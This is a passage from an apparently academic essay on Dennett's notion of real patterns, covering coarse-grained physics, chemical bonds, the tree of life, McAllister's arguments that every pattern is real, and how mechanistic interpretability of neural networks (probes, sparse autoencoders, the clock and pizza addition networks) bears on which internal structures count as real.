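If we instead put states 1 and 3 in group C, and states 2 and 4 in group D, the chance that a system in C is still there at the next step is 0.55 from state 1 but 0.7 from state 3. No rule stated only in terms of C and D can give both probabilities. Of the seven ways to sort this system's four states into two groups, only the division into A and B allows a rule stated in terms of the groups alone.

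C and D could still mislead someone who only watched the system. Over a long run, the system stays in C about 62 per cent of the times it is there, and a gambler could bet on that figure. He could do slightly better by remembering one more step, since the chance of staying is 61.4 per cent if the system was already in C and 63.3 per cent if it has just arrived from D, but a short record might not reveal the difference. If someone deliberately put the system in state 3, however, the chance of staying in C would be 70 per cent, and the gambler's figure would be clearly wrong.

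A coarse-graining can have a rule of its own and still not be worth using. If we put all four states in one group, the rule is that the system stays in that group. Whether the number of molecules in half a box is odd or even also follows its own rule, at least approximately. If we leave enough time between readings, each reading is equally likely to be odd or even, whatever the previous one was. That rule is self-contained but predicts no better than a coin toss, so we still need the separate requirement that a pattern be projectable.

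### Structure before objects

The mathematics that connects fluids with atoms does not determine what a fluid consists of. We could treat density as basic and get the mass of a region by adding up the density inside it, or treat the masses of regions as basic and define density as the ratio of mass to volume in ever smaller regions. These accounts differ about what the world contains, but Wallace notes that the equations are the same and that people who study fluids don't care which account is true. The same question arises for an electric field, which could be a thing spread through space or a property of space itself.

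Wallace concludes that a theory in physics represents the world through its mathematics, and that a list of objects and properties is secondary. Such a list, which he calls a "predicate precisification", puts the theory into ordinary language and always adds details that the theory leaves open. A good list is simple and helps people think, and physicists may use different lists for different tasks.

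On this view, fluids exist at large scales because the best verbal description of the large-scale theory refers to them, and atoms exist at smaller scales for the same reason. We seldom need to mention objects from both scales together, though physicists do say that a subatomic particle left a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber. Wallace thinks nothing more needs explaining about how the fluid relates to the atoms once we have the theories, the mathematics that connects them and their verbal descriptions.

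This account deals well with the apparent conflict between atoms and a continuous fluid, because neither description was supposed to be the one complete list of what is there. It is less clear that it answers the instrumentalist, who can accept every derivation and still ask why we should believe that the mathematics represents the world rather than just giving the right predictions. Wallace's realist answer is that structure is what successful theories get right, but the derivations don't prove this.

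The mathematics does not determine which structures matter, since the theory of atoms also instantiates the coin-toss rule for odd and even counts. Wallace says that whether one theory instantiates another is not a pragmatic question, and this seems right for exact rules. When the match is only approximate, the size of the error is a matter of fact, but someone has to decide how much error is acceptable. Wallace still needs Dennett's idea that real patterns help explain things in order to say why fluids belong in science and odd-or-even counts do not.

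Wallace is cautious about extending this beyond physics. Most other sciences combine some mathematics with a great deal of ordinary language and practical skill, so equations don't capture the full content of their theories. Biologists may understand viruses well without having an answer to whether viruses are alive. Still, he tentatively concludes that people have beliefs, because the intentional stance works and the best description of it refers to beliefs. Ladyman mentions two applications that are closer to physics. Vanessa Seifert analyses the chemical bond as a pattern in the charge of an atom's outer electrons, and Margarida Hermida treats the tree of life as a pattern in genealogical relationships.

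### The chemical bond

Chemists draw methane as a carbon atom joined to four hydrogen atoms by four lines, each standing for a bond. Quantum physics describes the same molecule as five nuclei and ten electrons, all interacting, and nothing in the basic equation corresponds to the four lines.

Nobody can solve that equation exactly for a molecule like methane, so chemists use approximations. One family of methods, which grew out of Walter Heitler and Fritz London's 1927 treatment of hydrogen, places pairs of electrons between neighbouring atoms. Another spreads each electron over the whole molecule. The chemist Gilbert Lewis had thought of a bond as something physical that holds two atoms together. Charles Coulson, who helped develop the second approach, wrote in 1955 that bonds do not exist and that chemists imagine them.

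Seifert argues that bonds are real patterns in the interactions between electrons and nuclei. She counts the independent variables in a chemical description because she thinks counting its bits makes little sense. Nearly all the methods reduce the number of variables by treating the heavy nuclei as fixed while the electrons move, and chemists reduce it further by ignoring carbon's two inner electrons. But this is not compression in Dennett's sense, because it shortens the description by leaving things out, which Millhouse argued can also happen with descriptions of faces.

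Counting variables also fails to single out the bonds in a molecule. The hydrogen atoms in methane interact in ways that can be described efficiently, but chemists do not draw bonds between them. Seifert therefore adds Ladyman and Ross's requirement that a real pattern figure in successful generalisations. Bonds between carbon and hydrogen help explain the reactions of many different molecules, while the interactions between methane's hydrogen atoms explain very little.

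Standard tables of energies let us check one such generalisation. Separating a mole of methane into atoms takes about 1,663 kilojoules, or 416 for each of its four carbon–hydrogen bonds. Ethane has six carbon–hydrogen bonds and one carbon–carbon bond. Separating a mole of it takes about 2,825 kilojoules, which leaves 329 for the carbon–carbon bond. Propane has eight carbon–hydrogen bonds and two carbon–carbon bonds, so it should take 3,986. The actual figure is about 4,000, so the prediction is wrong by less than half a per cent.

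Chemists often draw benzene as a ring of six carbon atoms joined by alternating single and double bonds. Adding hydrogen to the one double bond in a similar ring, cyclohexene, releases about 120 kilojoules per mole, so three double bonds should release about 360. Benzene releases only about 208, because its electrons spread around the whole ring and make it more stable than a ring with alternating bonds would be. Bonds between pairs of atoms, an excellent pattern in propane, are therefore a much poorer one in benzene, where methods that treat electrons as spread across the molecule do better.

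This resembles the failure of the fluid equations in thin air, but chemists have no single quantity like the distance between collisions for judging when to give up on localised bonds. They also use the word "bond" for rather different things, including a region where electrons are dense, an attraction between charged atoms, and an association between neighbouring water molecules. Seifert can correctly say that all of these are patterns of interaction, but so is much else in a molecule. What counts as a bond therefore has to depend mostly on the generalisations.

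Scerri (2024), a chemist and philosopher of chemistry, agrees that chemists tend to treat bonds as real while physicists often prefer to talk about energy, but he denies that these differences in practice and attitude show whether bonds are real. This is a good objection to arguments based on how chemists talk. It does not affect the argument from propane, because propane's energy would be just as predictable even if no chemist thought bonds were real.

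### The tree of life

In the simplest picture of evolution, every species has exactly one parent species, so all species fit on a single branching tree. *Trashing Life's Tree* (Franklin-Hall 2010) explains why some biologists have called this picture obsolete. Organisms can acquire genes from other species when foreign DNA enters a cell and becomes part of its genome. This process, lateral gene transfer, is especially common in bacteria and other organisms whose cells lack a nucleus. As a result, different genes in one organism can have different family trees.

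We can treat the transferred genes as exceptions to a rule, like the wrong dots in a bar-code frame, if there are few enough of them. Suppose we have 100 genes from each of ten species. There are 34,459,425 possible branching trees for ten species, so stating one tree takes about 25 bits. That is enough if all the genes share one tree, but stating a separate tree for every gene takes about 2,500 bits.

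Now suppose that 30 of the genes have each moved once between branches. Specifying which 30 takes about 85 bits. The tree has 18 branches, so there are at most 306 ways to move from one to another, and specifying each gene's move takes about eight bits. The whole description takes about 360 bits, still far fewer than 2,500. The single tree is then a real pattern with some noise. But a gene that has moved three times needs about 25 bits of corrections, as many as a tree of its own. If most genes have moved that often, using the single tree saves nothing.

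The tree of life may be real for animals, in which gene transfers between species are rare, and much less so for bacteria. Some biologists conclude that different groups of organisms need different models. Others reply that organisms can still form a tree even if the trees of their genes conflict. Both could be right, because they may be describing different data. A bacterium that takes in a foreign gene still came from one parent cell, so cell divisions can form a tree even when gene histories do not. Cell ancestry is not perfectly tree-like either, because mitochondria descend from bacteria that came to live inside other cells.

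Wallace's account of instantiation does not fit the tree of life well. Unlike a fluid, which has a current state and a rule for how that state changes, the tree is a record of what has already happened, so there is no higher-level rule $R$ to compare with the lower-level one. The tree is still projectable, which shows that a pattern can support predictions about unseen data without having dynamics of its own. For example, whales are more closely related to hippos than to horses, so if biologists sequence a gene in all three for the first time, they can expect the whale's version to be closer to the hippo's.

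### Do higher-level patterns cause anything?

If the atoms in a box determine everything that will happen there, it is hard to see what the pressure could cause. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made this objection famous in the case of minds. If the state of someone's neurons is enough to make her arm move, then her wish to move it seems to make no difference, unless the wish is identical to that state or the movement has two complete causes. Wallace can't easily reply that the higher-level thing is identical to the lower-level one, since he rejected that answer for fluids.

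*Patterns, Information, and Causation* (Andersen 2017) uses Dennett's patterns to say what causes and effects are. Each is a pattern with criteria for identifying it and a limit on how much noise it can tolerate. Actual causes and effects are patterns that occur at some place and time in what the philosopher Wesley Salmon called the causal nexus, the network of physical processes and their interactions. In Andersen's account, this network takes the place of the dots in Dennett's frames, and causation consists of informational relations between the patterns in it.

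Andersen describes these relations in phase space, where each point represents a complete state of the system. We can picture a pattern as a region of this space, with patterns that tolerate more noise taking up larger regions. All the molecular arrangements with a given pressure make up one such region, so the pressure and the molecules don't compete as causes, just as a black bar doesn't compete with the dots that make it up.

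Andersen also holds that causes have a privileged grain size, a level of detail that suits them best. The four-state system is a simple illustration of what this could mean. If someone sets it to one of its four states at random, knowing whether that state is in A or B gives 0.40 bits of information about which of those groups comes next. Knowing the exact state adds nothing, so the coarser description contains all the detail relevant to this prediction. If the states are grouped into C and D instead, knowing the group gives only 0.106 bits about the next group, and knowing the exact state raises this to 0.119.

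Information alone does not make one thing a cause of another, since in a bar-code frame each black dot carries information about the next without affecting it. Andersen also requires patterns to occur in a network of physical processes. James Woodward's interventionist account adds a more practical test, by which one variable causes another if changing the first, without changing the second by some other route, would change the second. Pumping more air into a tyre raises its pressure and stretches the rubber, so the pressure counts as a cause of the stretching.

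This test works only if it does not matter how someone makes the change. Moving the four-state system from B to A raises its chance of being in A at the next step from 0.2 to 0.9, whichever state in A it enters. Putting it in C has no single effect of this kind. Raising total cholesterol likewise has no single effect on heart disease, because the total combines different kinds of cholesterol, and raising one kind is more dangerous than raising another. Researchers who use causal abstraction to study neural networks also have to find groupings for which interventions have consistent effects.

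A defender of Kim's objection could reply that we should hold all the molecules fixed and change only the pressure. Nobody can do that, because the pressure depends on what the molecules do. Interventionists reasonably answer that an impossible experiment can't show that pressure has no effects. They can also agree that pressure adds no force to those between molecules without giving up the claim that it is a cause, because if causes had to add a force of their own, atoms would not be causes either.

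Beliefs are harder to test than pressure, because people can hold the same belief for different reasons. Two people may both believe that lunch is free, but one who read Dennett's sign may behave differently from one who heard about the offer from a friend. If such differences have little effect on what people do next, the belief works like group A. If they have a large effect, the belief is more like total cholesterol, and we would need to divide it into finer states before asking what it causes.

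## Can any criterion rule a pattern out?

Dennett, Ladyman and Ross, and Millhouse disagree about which patterns are real, but they all assume that some are not. McAllister argues instead that no criterion can rule out any pattern, so if one pattern in a set of data is real, they all are.

### A pattern and a remainder

McAllister defines a pattern as an additive component of a set of data. If the data are a string of numbers $E$, we can choose any other string $A$ of the same length and write

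$$E = A + R_A$$

where the remainder $R_A$ is the difference between the two. For example, the data 5, 3, 8, 6 are the sum of the pattern 1, 2, 3, 4 and the remainder 4, 1, 5, 2. They are also the sum of 9, 9, 0, 0 and −4, −6, 8, 6. Subtraction never fails, so every set of data contains every pattern of its own length, with some amount of noise.

Scientists often make use of this freedom. Oceanographers find several patterns in measurements of sea height. The largest is a bulge at the equator, where the surface is about 20 kilometres farther from the Earth's centre than at the poles, because the Earth rotates. Uneven gravity also creates broad hills and valleys, so the sea around Iceland is some 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka. On a smaller scale, tides, currents, winds and differences in salinity help to make the Pacific end of the Panama Canal about 0.2 metres higher than the Atlantic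 end. The bulge is simple to describe but leaves large discrepancies with the measurements. Including the smaller patterns reduces these discrepancies but makes the description longer.

Botanists do the same with an index of photosynthesis in evergreen conifers. They attribute its daily cycle to one group of pigments, its changes over a few days to how much water the leaves hold in warm and cold spells, and its seasonal cycle to the changing ratio of two other kinds of pigment.

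McAllister's argument starts from the idea that we can learn about structures in the world only through the patterns they cause in data. If two supposed structures would produce the same data, we have no basis for distinguishing them. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that a magnet moving past a wire and a wire moving past a magnet produced a current by two different mechanisms. In 1905 Einstein pointed out that the measurements were the same in both cases, and concluded that only the relative motion mattered. By the same reasoning, anyone who says that structures in the world cause some patterns but not others has to identify a detectable difference between the two kinds of pattern.

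McAllister places two restrictions on what this difference could be. It must not presuppose which structures exist, since that is what we are trying to find out. It also must not depend on our interests or conventions. We could decide to study only patterns with less than 10 per cent noise, but that decision could not determine what the world contains. If nothing meets both restrictions, we must accept either that all patterns are evidence of structures or that talk of "real" patterns is empty.

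McAllister has drawn different conclusions from this argument. In *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets* (1997), he held that investigators simply stipulate which patterns count as phenomena, and he called the objections to counting every pattern as a phenomenon overwhelming. By 2009 he thought that the world contains every possible structure, a view he also defended in *The Ontology of Patterns in Empirical Data* (2010). The two positions are closer than they sound, because he still treats "phenomenon" as a label for whatever a research project is about. He added that the patterns nobody chooses to study are equally real.

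### The properties of the noise

The noise around a pattern might help show whether the pattern is real. Woodward's *Data and phenomena* (2009) defended the distinction he had drawn with Bogen, and McAllister reports him as suggesting that a pattern does not correspond to a phenomenon if the noise around it is not random.

In *What do patterns in empirical data tell us*, McAllister (2009) answered with measurements of microwave radiation from the sky. Cosmologists find a uniform glow at about 2.7 kelvin, which they take as evidence of how matter and radiation separated in the early universe. They also find that one side of the sky is warmer than the other by a few thousandths of a degree, because the Earth is moving. Fluctuations of less than a ten-thousandth of a degree are evidence that the universe is flat. If we treat only these fluctuations as the pattern, the noise includes the difference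 between the warm and cool sides of the sky and is therefore far from random, but no cosmologist rejects the fluctuations for this reason.

This is a good objection to judging each pattern by the noise it leaves when taken alone. Dennett's criterion can avoid it, because one description can contain several rules. If a description of the sky states the uniform glow, the warm and cool sides and the fluctuations together, it leaves much less to list as exceptions.

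Woodward also pointed out that scientists bring assumptions to their data. If they have good reason to think that the melting point of an element depends only on its atomic number, they will look for a single value in the scattered readings for lead. McAllister replied that the support for this assumption must itself be a pattern in earlier data, and that we can also ask why that pattern is real.

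### Prediction

Suppose two patterns, P and Q, have the same level of noise in one set of data. In a later set, Q has more noise but P does not. We would say that P is projectable and Q is not. McAllister objects that Q, like every pattern, is still present in the later data, and that we have learned only that its noise is higher than we thought. To call Q unreal, we would have to treat the original noise level as a boundary between what exists and what does not, and he sees no reason to do so.

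The objection works against a fixed noise level, but Dennett asked whether a pattern supports predictions that are better than chance, and nobody stipulates the level of chance. Suppose someone records 900 coin tosses and proposes the record itself as a pattern. It fits those tosses with no noise. About half its predictions for the next 900 will be wrong, which is as bad as having no pattern. McAllister can describe this as revising the noise level from zero to 50 per cent, but 50 per cent is the level at which the record carries no information about the new tosses. If it were wrong 60 per cent of the time, it would carry some information, and a gambler could make money by betting against it.

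McAllister also imagines a data set that contains every observation scientists will ever make. Nothing is left to predict, and he is right that the order in which people made the observations is irrelevant to what exists. But a model that assigns probabilities to observations can encode them, using more bits for the more surprising ones, and the total is the same in any order. If a pattern shortens the description of the complete data set, it would therefore have helped someone predict later observations from earlier ones, on average, whatever the order. So the example does not show that projectability is irrelevant, because predicting well and saving bits amount to the same thing for a complete record.

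### Rearranging the noise

McAllister also argues against using economy of description as a criterion. Suppose a structure in the world causes one pattern, and nothing causes another pattern, Q. In one experiment, the caused pattern gives the shortest description of the data. An experimenter then leaves the structure alone but rearranges everything else that affects the data, choosing the new noise so that Q gives the shortest description. Economy of description now favours Q, even though nothing causes it.

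We can try this with a bar-code frame. Suppose the structure is a program that prints bars ten dots wide, and Q is the same bars shifted two dots to the right, so that the two patterns disagree on 180 of the 900 dots. After printing, the experimenter changes dots until Q matches 90 per cent of them, with the errors scattered at random. The original bars then match about 74 per cent. For the table, we assume that the rule for either set of bars takes 100 bits. We also include a pattern made by tossing a coin for every dot.

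| Pattern | Bits to state it | Wrong dots | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bars | 100 | 26% | 744 | 844 |
| Shifted bars | 100 | 10% | 422 | 522 |
| Random dots | 900 | 50% | 900 | 1,800 |
| No pattern (bit map) | 0 | n/a | n/a | 900 |

Dennett asked only for a description shorter than the bit map, and both sets of bars provide one. McAllister's argument defeats a stricter version of the criterion, in which only the pattern with the shortest description is real. Under that version, we would have to reject the original bars, although the program still prints them.

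The experimenter could add even more noise, until using the original bars no longer shortened the description of the frame. Dennett would then say that the frame does not contain them. This is not a serious problem, because it implies only that this frame is poor evidence of the bars, not that the program never printed them. If static drowns out a radio station in one recording, we can still learn about the station from a better one.

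The claim that Q has no cause in the new frame is also doubtful. If someone fixes a description's rule and code in advance, the chance that it will save 378 bits on a series of fair coin tosses is at most one in $2^{378}$. The shifted bars save that much because the experimenter aimed at them, so they are excellent evidence of what the experimenter did.

The random dots are as much an additive component of the frame as the bars are, and the remainder is a list of the dots that would have to change. But stating the random pattern takes about 900 bits, and it matches the frame on only about half the dots, so listing the exceptions takes about another 900. The total is about twice the length of the bit map. Nearly all patterns are like this. A pattern can save ten bits on some frame only if it can be described in at most 890 bits, and fewer than one in 500 patterns can.

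Not all patterns in data save bits, contrary to McAllister's conclusion that they all share the properties these criteria use. The count of bits also doesn't presuppose any particular structure or depend on what anyone wants to study, though the choice of programming language can decide close cases.

The patterns that oceanographers use easily meet Dennett's criterion. Recording heights to the nearest centimetre over a range of 20 kilometres takes about 21 bits per reading. Once we subtract the bulge at the equator, the heights vary by less than 200 metres, so about 14 bits are enough. McAllister claimed in 2003 that empirical data are algorithmically random and therefore incompressible, and replied to three critics of the claim, Twardy, Gardner and Dowe, in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data* (2005). If the claim were true, Dennett's criterion would exclude every pattern in science,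 but the saving of seven bits per reading is a clear counterexample.

### Only one pattern for each set of data?

Ladyman and Ross also excluded a pattern if a physically possible device could do without it. McAllister's complaint that this presupposes physics is fair given their wording, because they appeal to what is possible according to physics. They could instead appeal to what is actually possible, regardless of present theories. The definition would then assume nothing about which theories are true, but nobody could apply it without relying on a theory.

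He also objects that the condition allows at most one real pattern in any set of data, and that they give no reason to think the world is like this. Preferring one pattern would then be only a matter of convenience. The objection would be strong if the condition had that effect, but Suñé and Martínez's example of a string with several real parts suggests that it does not. One pattern makes another redundant only if it supplies what the other was needed for. Nobody can calculate the tides from the bulge at the equator, or the bulge from the tides, so both can be real. The objection has some force when two patterns serve exactly the same purpose, because the condition then keeps only the simpler one, and it is hard to see why simplicity should determine which is real.

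### Does every component have a cause?

McAllister argues that the world causes the whole of every measurement, so something in the world must cause each component of it. If a component had no cause, he argues, the whole measurement would have no definite value.

The first step is open to question. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing determines exactly when a radioactive atom decays, yet the time that a detector records is definite. But even if every measurement has a complete cause, it doesn't follow that every component of it has one. Suppose Ann puts five coins in a jar and Ben puts in two. The total of seven can also be split into three and four, but neither of them put in three coins or four.

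Suppose that after oceanographers measure the sea, someone makes up a list of heights by tossing coins. The list and a suitable remainder add up to the measurements, so the list is an additive component of them. Different tosses would have produced a different component even if the sea had been the same, so the coins, not the sea, explain the list. McAllister (2026) says only that some subset of the factors acting on the sea determines each component, but no such subset determines this one.

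The list is no better as evidence, because it would have been a component of the measurements whatever they had been. We therefore learn nothing about the sea from finding it there. Something is evidence of a structure only if we would be less likely to find it without the structure. We can learn from the size of the remainder, but McAllister holds that this is irrelevant to whether a pattern is evidence. Cosmologists subtract the uniform glow from their map of the sky, then subtract a pattern with a warm side and a cool side. They infer that the Earth is moving because the second subtraction removes most of the remaining variation. They could have subtracted the same pattern from any map, but if doing so had increased the variation, they would have concluded that the sky has no such pattern.

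McAllister supports his view with cases in which scientists found useful data in what others had treated as noise. Astronomers who studied the light of stars ignored the lines that ozone in the atmosphere added to their records, and Elizabeth Griffin later used those lines to work out how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were investigating radio reflections from satellites when they came across the microwave radiation that cosmologists now study. These cases show that noise often contains further patterns, so scientists should not assume that what they ignore has no structure. But in each case researchers found a particular pattern that stood out, so the cases do not support the claim that every way of dividing up the noise corresponds to something.

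Even a component that saves many bits may have no cause of its own. A lamp that is on for ten seconds and off for ten seconds produces a square wave, which mathematicians can write as a sum of infinitely many smooth waves. The slowest of these accounts for about 81 per cent of the variation in brightness, but nobody can use the lamp's single switch to remove that wave and leave the rest. In 2009, McAllister treated distinct patterns as evidence of distinct structures, and argued that if one structure produced many patterns, we might as well call each of its aspects a structure. But "structure" would then mean little more than "component", and the claim that the world contains all possible structures would mean only that we can always subtract a component from the data. By 2026 he had left the number of structures open and called the one-to-one match between patterns and structures a hunch.

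The lamp is also a problem for Dennett if we expect his criterion to count causes. Saving bits shows that data have some order, but it can't show how many separate things produced that order.

### Robust patterns

The philosopher Katherine Brading replied to McAllister at a symposium in 2008. In *Autonomous patterns and scientific realism*, she accepts that every pattern fits any data with some amount of noise, but denies that all patterns are equally robust. Scientists can reproduce a robust pattern by repeating a procedure, and can find it by different procedures, while keeping the noise within specified limits.

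She compares this with Newton's first law, by which a body moves uniformly unless a force acts on it. We could choose any body, say that no force acts on it, and invent forces to explain how everything else moves. Remarkably, though, we can choose a standard of uniform motion under which all the other bodies obey simple laws of force, and the world might have been otherwise. Testing the law this way is somewhat circular, yet we still learn something about the world from it. Brading thinks that McAllister has to show why the circularity in robustness is any worse. If his argument is just general scepticism about whether we can learn from experience, it raises no special difficulty for patterns. She finds a similar reply in *Data and phenomena* (2000), Glymour's comment on McAllister's 1997 paper.

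Psillos (2014), in *Regularities, Natural Patterns and Laws of Nature*, also thinks that being an additive component isn't enough to make something a pattern. He defines a pattern as a network of similarities and differences that recurs among different things, such as the elliptical shape of the planets' orbits. A list of coin tosses that appears once has nothing in it that recurs. But he distinguishes laws of nature from accidental regularities by how natural the properties they involve are, and expects physics to supply the most natural ones. McAllister's ban on presupposing structures would rule out this appeal to natural properties.

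We cannot tell from a pattern's robustness what it is evidence of. Radio astronomers repeatedly recorded signals, called perytons, that resembled fast radio bursts from outside our galaxy. As patterns in the data, they were stronger and more stable than those bursts. *What's the Signal?* describes how Petroff and colleagues reproduced the perytons by opening the door of a running microwave oven in the observatory's break room. Once staff stopped using the oven during observations, the perytons disappeared.

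McAllister can fairly say that the perytons were evidence of a structure in the world, namely the oven. Calling them artefacts meant only that they had the wrong cause. The random list of sea heights involves a different kind of mistake, because no change to the sea would make it appear or disappear.

Brading also grants McAllister that different patterns are robust in different contexts and for different purposes, so a theory's success in one area does not show that the world has one structure independent of context. McAllister's examples make this persuasive. For example, there is no single correct way to divide the height of the sea into pattern and noise, and oceanographers have no reason to look for one.

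### A limit on the interpretation map

Millhouse's preference for patterns that need only a short interpretation map also counts against the random list. A map from the measurements to the list has to contain the list itself, so the list may not reflect anything about the sea.

Whether this meets McAllister's restrictions depends on how we use it. A fixed maximum length would be a convention, like a noise level of 10 per cent, but Millhouse's ranking of patterns does not depend on what anyone wants to study. McAllister asks whether all patterns are real or only some, and does not consider that they might be more or less real. There is also a natural dividing line, which is whether the map and its corrections together take fewer bits than a plain list of what the map gets right.

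Millhouse has more difficulty avoiding presupposed structures, because a map has to start from some description of the low-level states. McAllister's definition of a pattern has the same problem. The botanists' index of photosynthesis, for instance, is the difference between how strongly leaves reflect light at two wavelengths, divided by the sum of the two reflectances. Patterns that add up to the index do not add up to either reflectance, so what counts as an additive component depends on which quantity the botanists choose to record. A ban on all prior assumptions would therefore rule out McAllister's argument along with Millhouse's criterion. It seems more reasonable to forbid only assuming the structure whose reality is in question, and Millhouse does not assume it. An engineer can work out how long a map from voltages to the steps of a program has to be without assuming that the computer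 runs the program.

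## What would make a structure inside a neural network real?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a neural network uses by studying its weights and activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can repeat any run exactly and change any number in the computation. However, researchers lack an agreed higher-level description of the network.

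### Features as directions

Many single units in a neural network respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a unit that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers therefore usually look to combinations of units for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. In a layer of 512 units, the activations on one input are a list of 512 numbers, or a point in a space with 512 dimensions. A direction in that space is a list of 512 weights. Researchers read a feature along a direction by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.

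A layer can hold more features than it has units. Suppose a layer has two units and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many networks set negative numbers to zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If two features are present together, each at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each appears at half its true strength. This works well as long as features rarely occur together. According to the superposition hypothesis, real networks do this on a large scale, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. Bereska and Gavves treat this as a hypothesis, supported mainly by small artificial networks.

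*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea that features are a network's basic components as "a core, if not universal, working assumption" of the field. It also notes that researchers use "feature" both for the direction inside the network and for the property outside it, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the direction a vehicle and the property its content. The distinction matters because researchers can give a well-chosen direction the wrong label. For example, a direction labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" because it responds to photographs of the bridge might respond just as strongly to any red bridge.

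### Probes, dictionaries, circuits and swaps

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen property from activations. They collect inputs for which they already know the property, record the activations, and adjust the probe until its predictions are mostly right. A linear probe only compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, while a non-linear probe is itself a small neural network.

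A sparse autoencoder does not need anyone to choose a property in advance. It rebuilds a list of activations $a$ from a dictionary of directions $d_1, \dots, d_N$:

$$a \approx s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + \dots + s_N d_N$$

On any one input, nearly all the strengths $s_i$ are zero. The dictionary usually has many more items than the layer has units. Researchers name an item afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is active.

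A circuit is a small group of a network's parts that together do a recognisable job, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. Researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling the other parts and checking whether the network can still do the job.

Causal abstraction is a stricter test of what activations do. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers suspect that it adds the first two and then the third, with certain activations holding the first sum. They run the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then copy those activations from the second run into the first and let the first run finish. If they are right, the network will output 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct answer to either problem. If the activations make no difference, it will still output 6. This checks Millhouse's faithfulness requirement in states that the network would never reach by itself.

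Each method supplies an interpretation map, but some maps have much more freedom than others. The table gives illustrative sizes for a layer of 512 units, except for the circuit, which comes from a network of 144 parts.

| Method | What the map contains | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for a yes-or-no property | One weighted sum and a threshold | 513 numbers |
| Non-linear probe with 128 units of its own | A small network | About 66,000 numbers |
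| Sparse autoencoder with 4,096 items | A dictionary and a rule for finding the strengths | About 4.2 million numbers |
| Circuit of 10 parts | A list of parts, and a label for each | About 49 bits, plus the labels |
| Causal abstraction with a free choice of perpendicular directions | A rotation of the whole layer | Up to 130,816 numbers |

The size of a map limits how much an interpreter could have added, but the source of its numbers also matters. Researchers fit a sparse autoencoder to the activations alone, so its 4.2 million numbers cannot contain the answers to a question chosen later. A probe learns from labelled examples, so a large enough probe can learn to compute the labels itself. A circuit has a short list of parts, and most of the interpretation is in the labels researchers give them.

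### The clock and the pizza

Networks that do simple arithmetic are a good test of the criteria, because researchers can examine them on every possible input. Addition modulo 59 means adding two numbers from 0 to 58 and subtracting 59 if the total is 59 or more, so 40 + 30 = 11. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do sums of this kind. Transformers are networks with a step called attention, which mixes information from different places in the input. The researchers found that the networks carried out addition as rotation.

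A clock face works in the same way. The network places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ and the frequency $k$ is how many times the numbers go round the circle. Adding $a$ and $b$ then means adding their angles. The network gives every candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

which is highest when $c$ is correct. To add two angles given only as positions on a circle, the network has to multiply coordinates, since $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$. Attention can do this.

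Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they held constant, which leaves it without an easy way to multiply. Both learned the task, and both placed the numbers on circles. The network with constant attention seemed to average the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line, or which slice of the pizza, the midpoint is on. The scores become

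$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is close to zero when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network compensates for this by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, it answered 32.8 per cent of the sums correctly, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

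To apply Dennett's criterion to these networks, we have to decide which data the pattern is supposed to be in. The most obvious choice is the networks' answers. Listing the answers for all 3,481 pairs of numbers takes about 20,500 bits, and the rule for addition modulo 59 reproduces the list in far fewer. Neither the clock method nor the pizza method shortens the description further, so, as with Millhouse's two calculators, the answers can't show which method either network uses.

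The scores are more informative. The network with constant attention scores 59 candidates for each pair, giving 205,379 scores in all. After Zhong and colleagues reduced the network to one circle, the pizza formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula 75.4 per cent. If the errors follow a bell curve, the clock formula saves about 208,000 bits on a record of the scores and the pizza formula about 712,000, before subtracting the few dozen bits needed to state either formula. The pizza formula is clearly the better description. But any saving is enough under Dennett's criterion, so the clock also counts as a real pattern in the scores, even though the network does not add angles.

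Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations of a network to match more than its outputs. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has what they call explanatory faithfulness to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer closely match the network's own. The verdict on these networks changed when the data were activations.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had released. They grouped the units in the layer after attention by frequency and recorded what each unit received for all 3,481 pairs. If attention had already added the angles, pairs with the same sum would land on the same point, and the whole group would show 59 points on a circle. Instead the points filled a disc, just as they did in the pizza network.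 The reason is that most of these units receive a sum of the form

$$\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\varphi) = (\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\varphi-(\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\varphi$$

Only $\varphi$ differs from unit to unit, so the two expressions in brackets determine what every unit in the group receives. These expressions are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. In the released network, two numbers for each input accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation across the group. This is the kind of compression Dennett had in mind, and it comes from the activations themselves.

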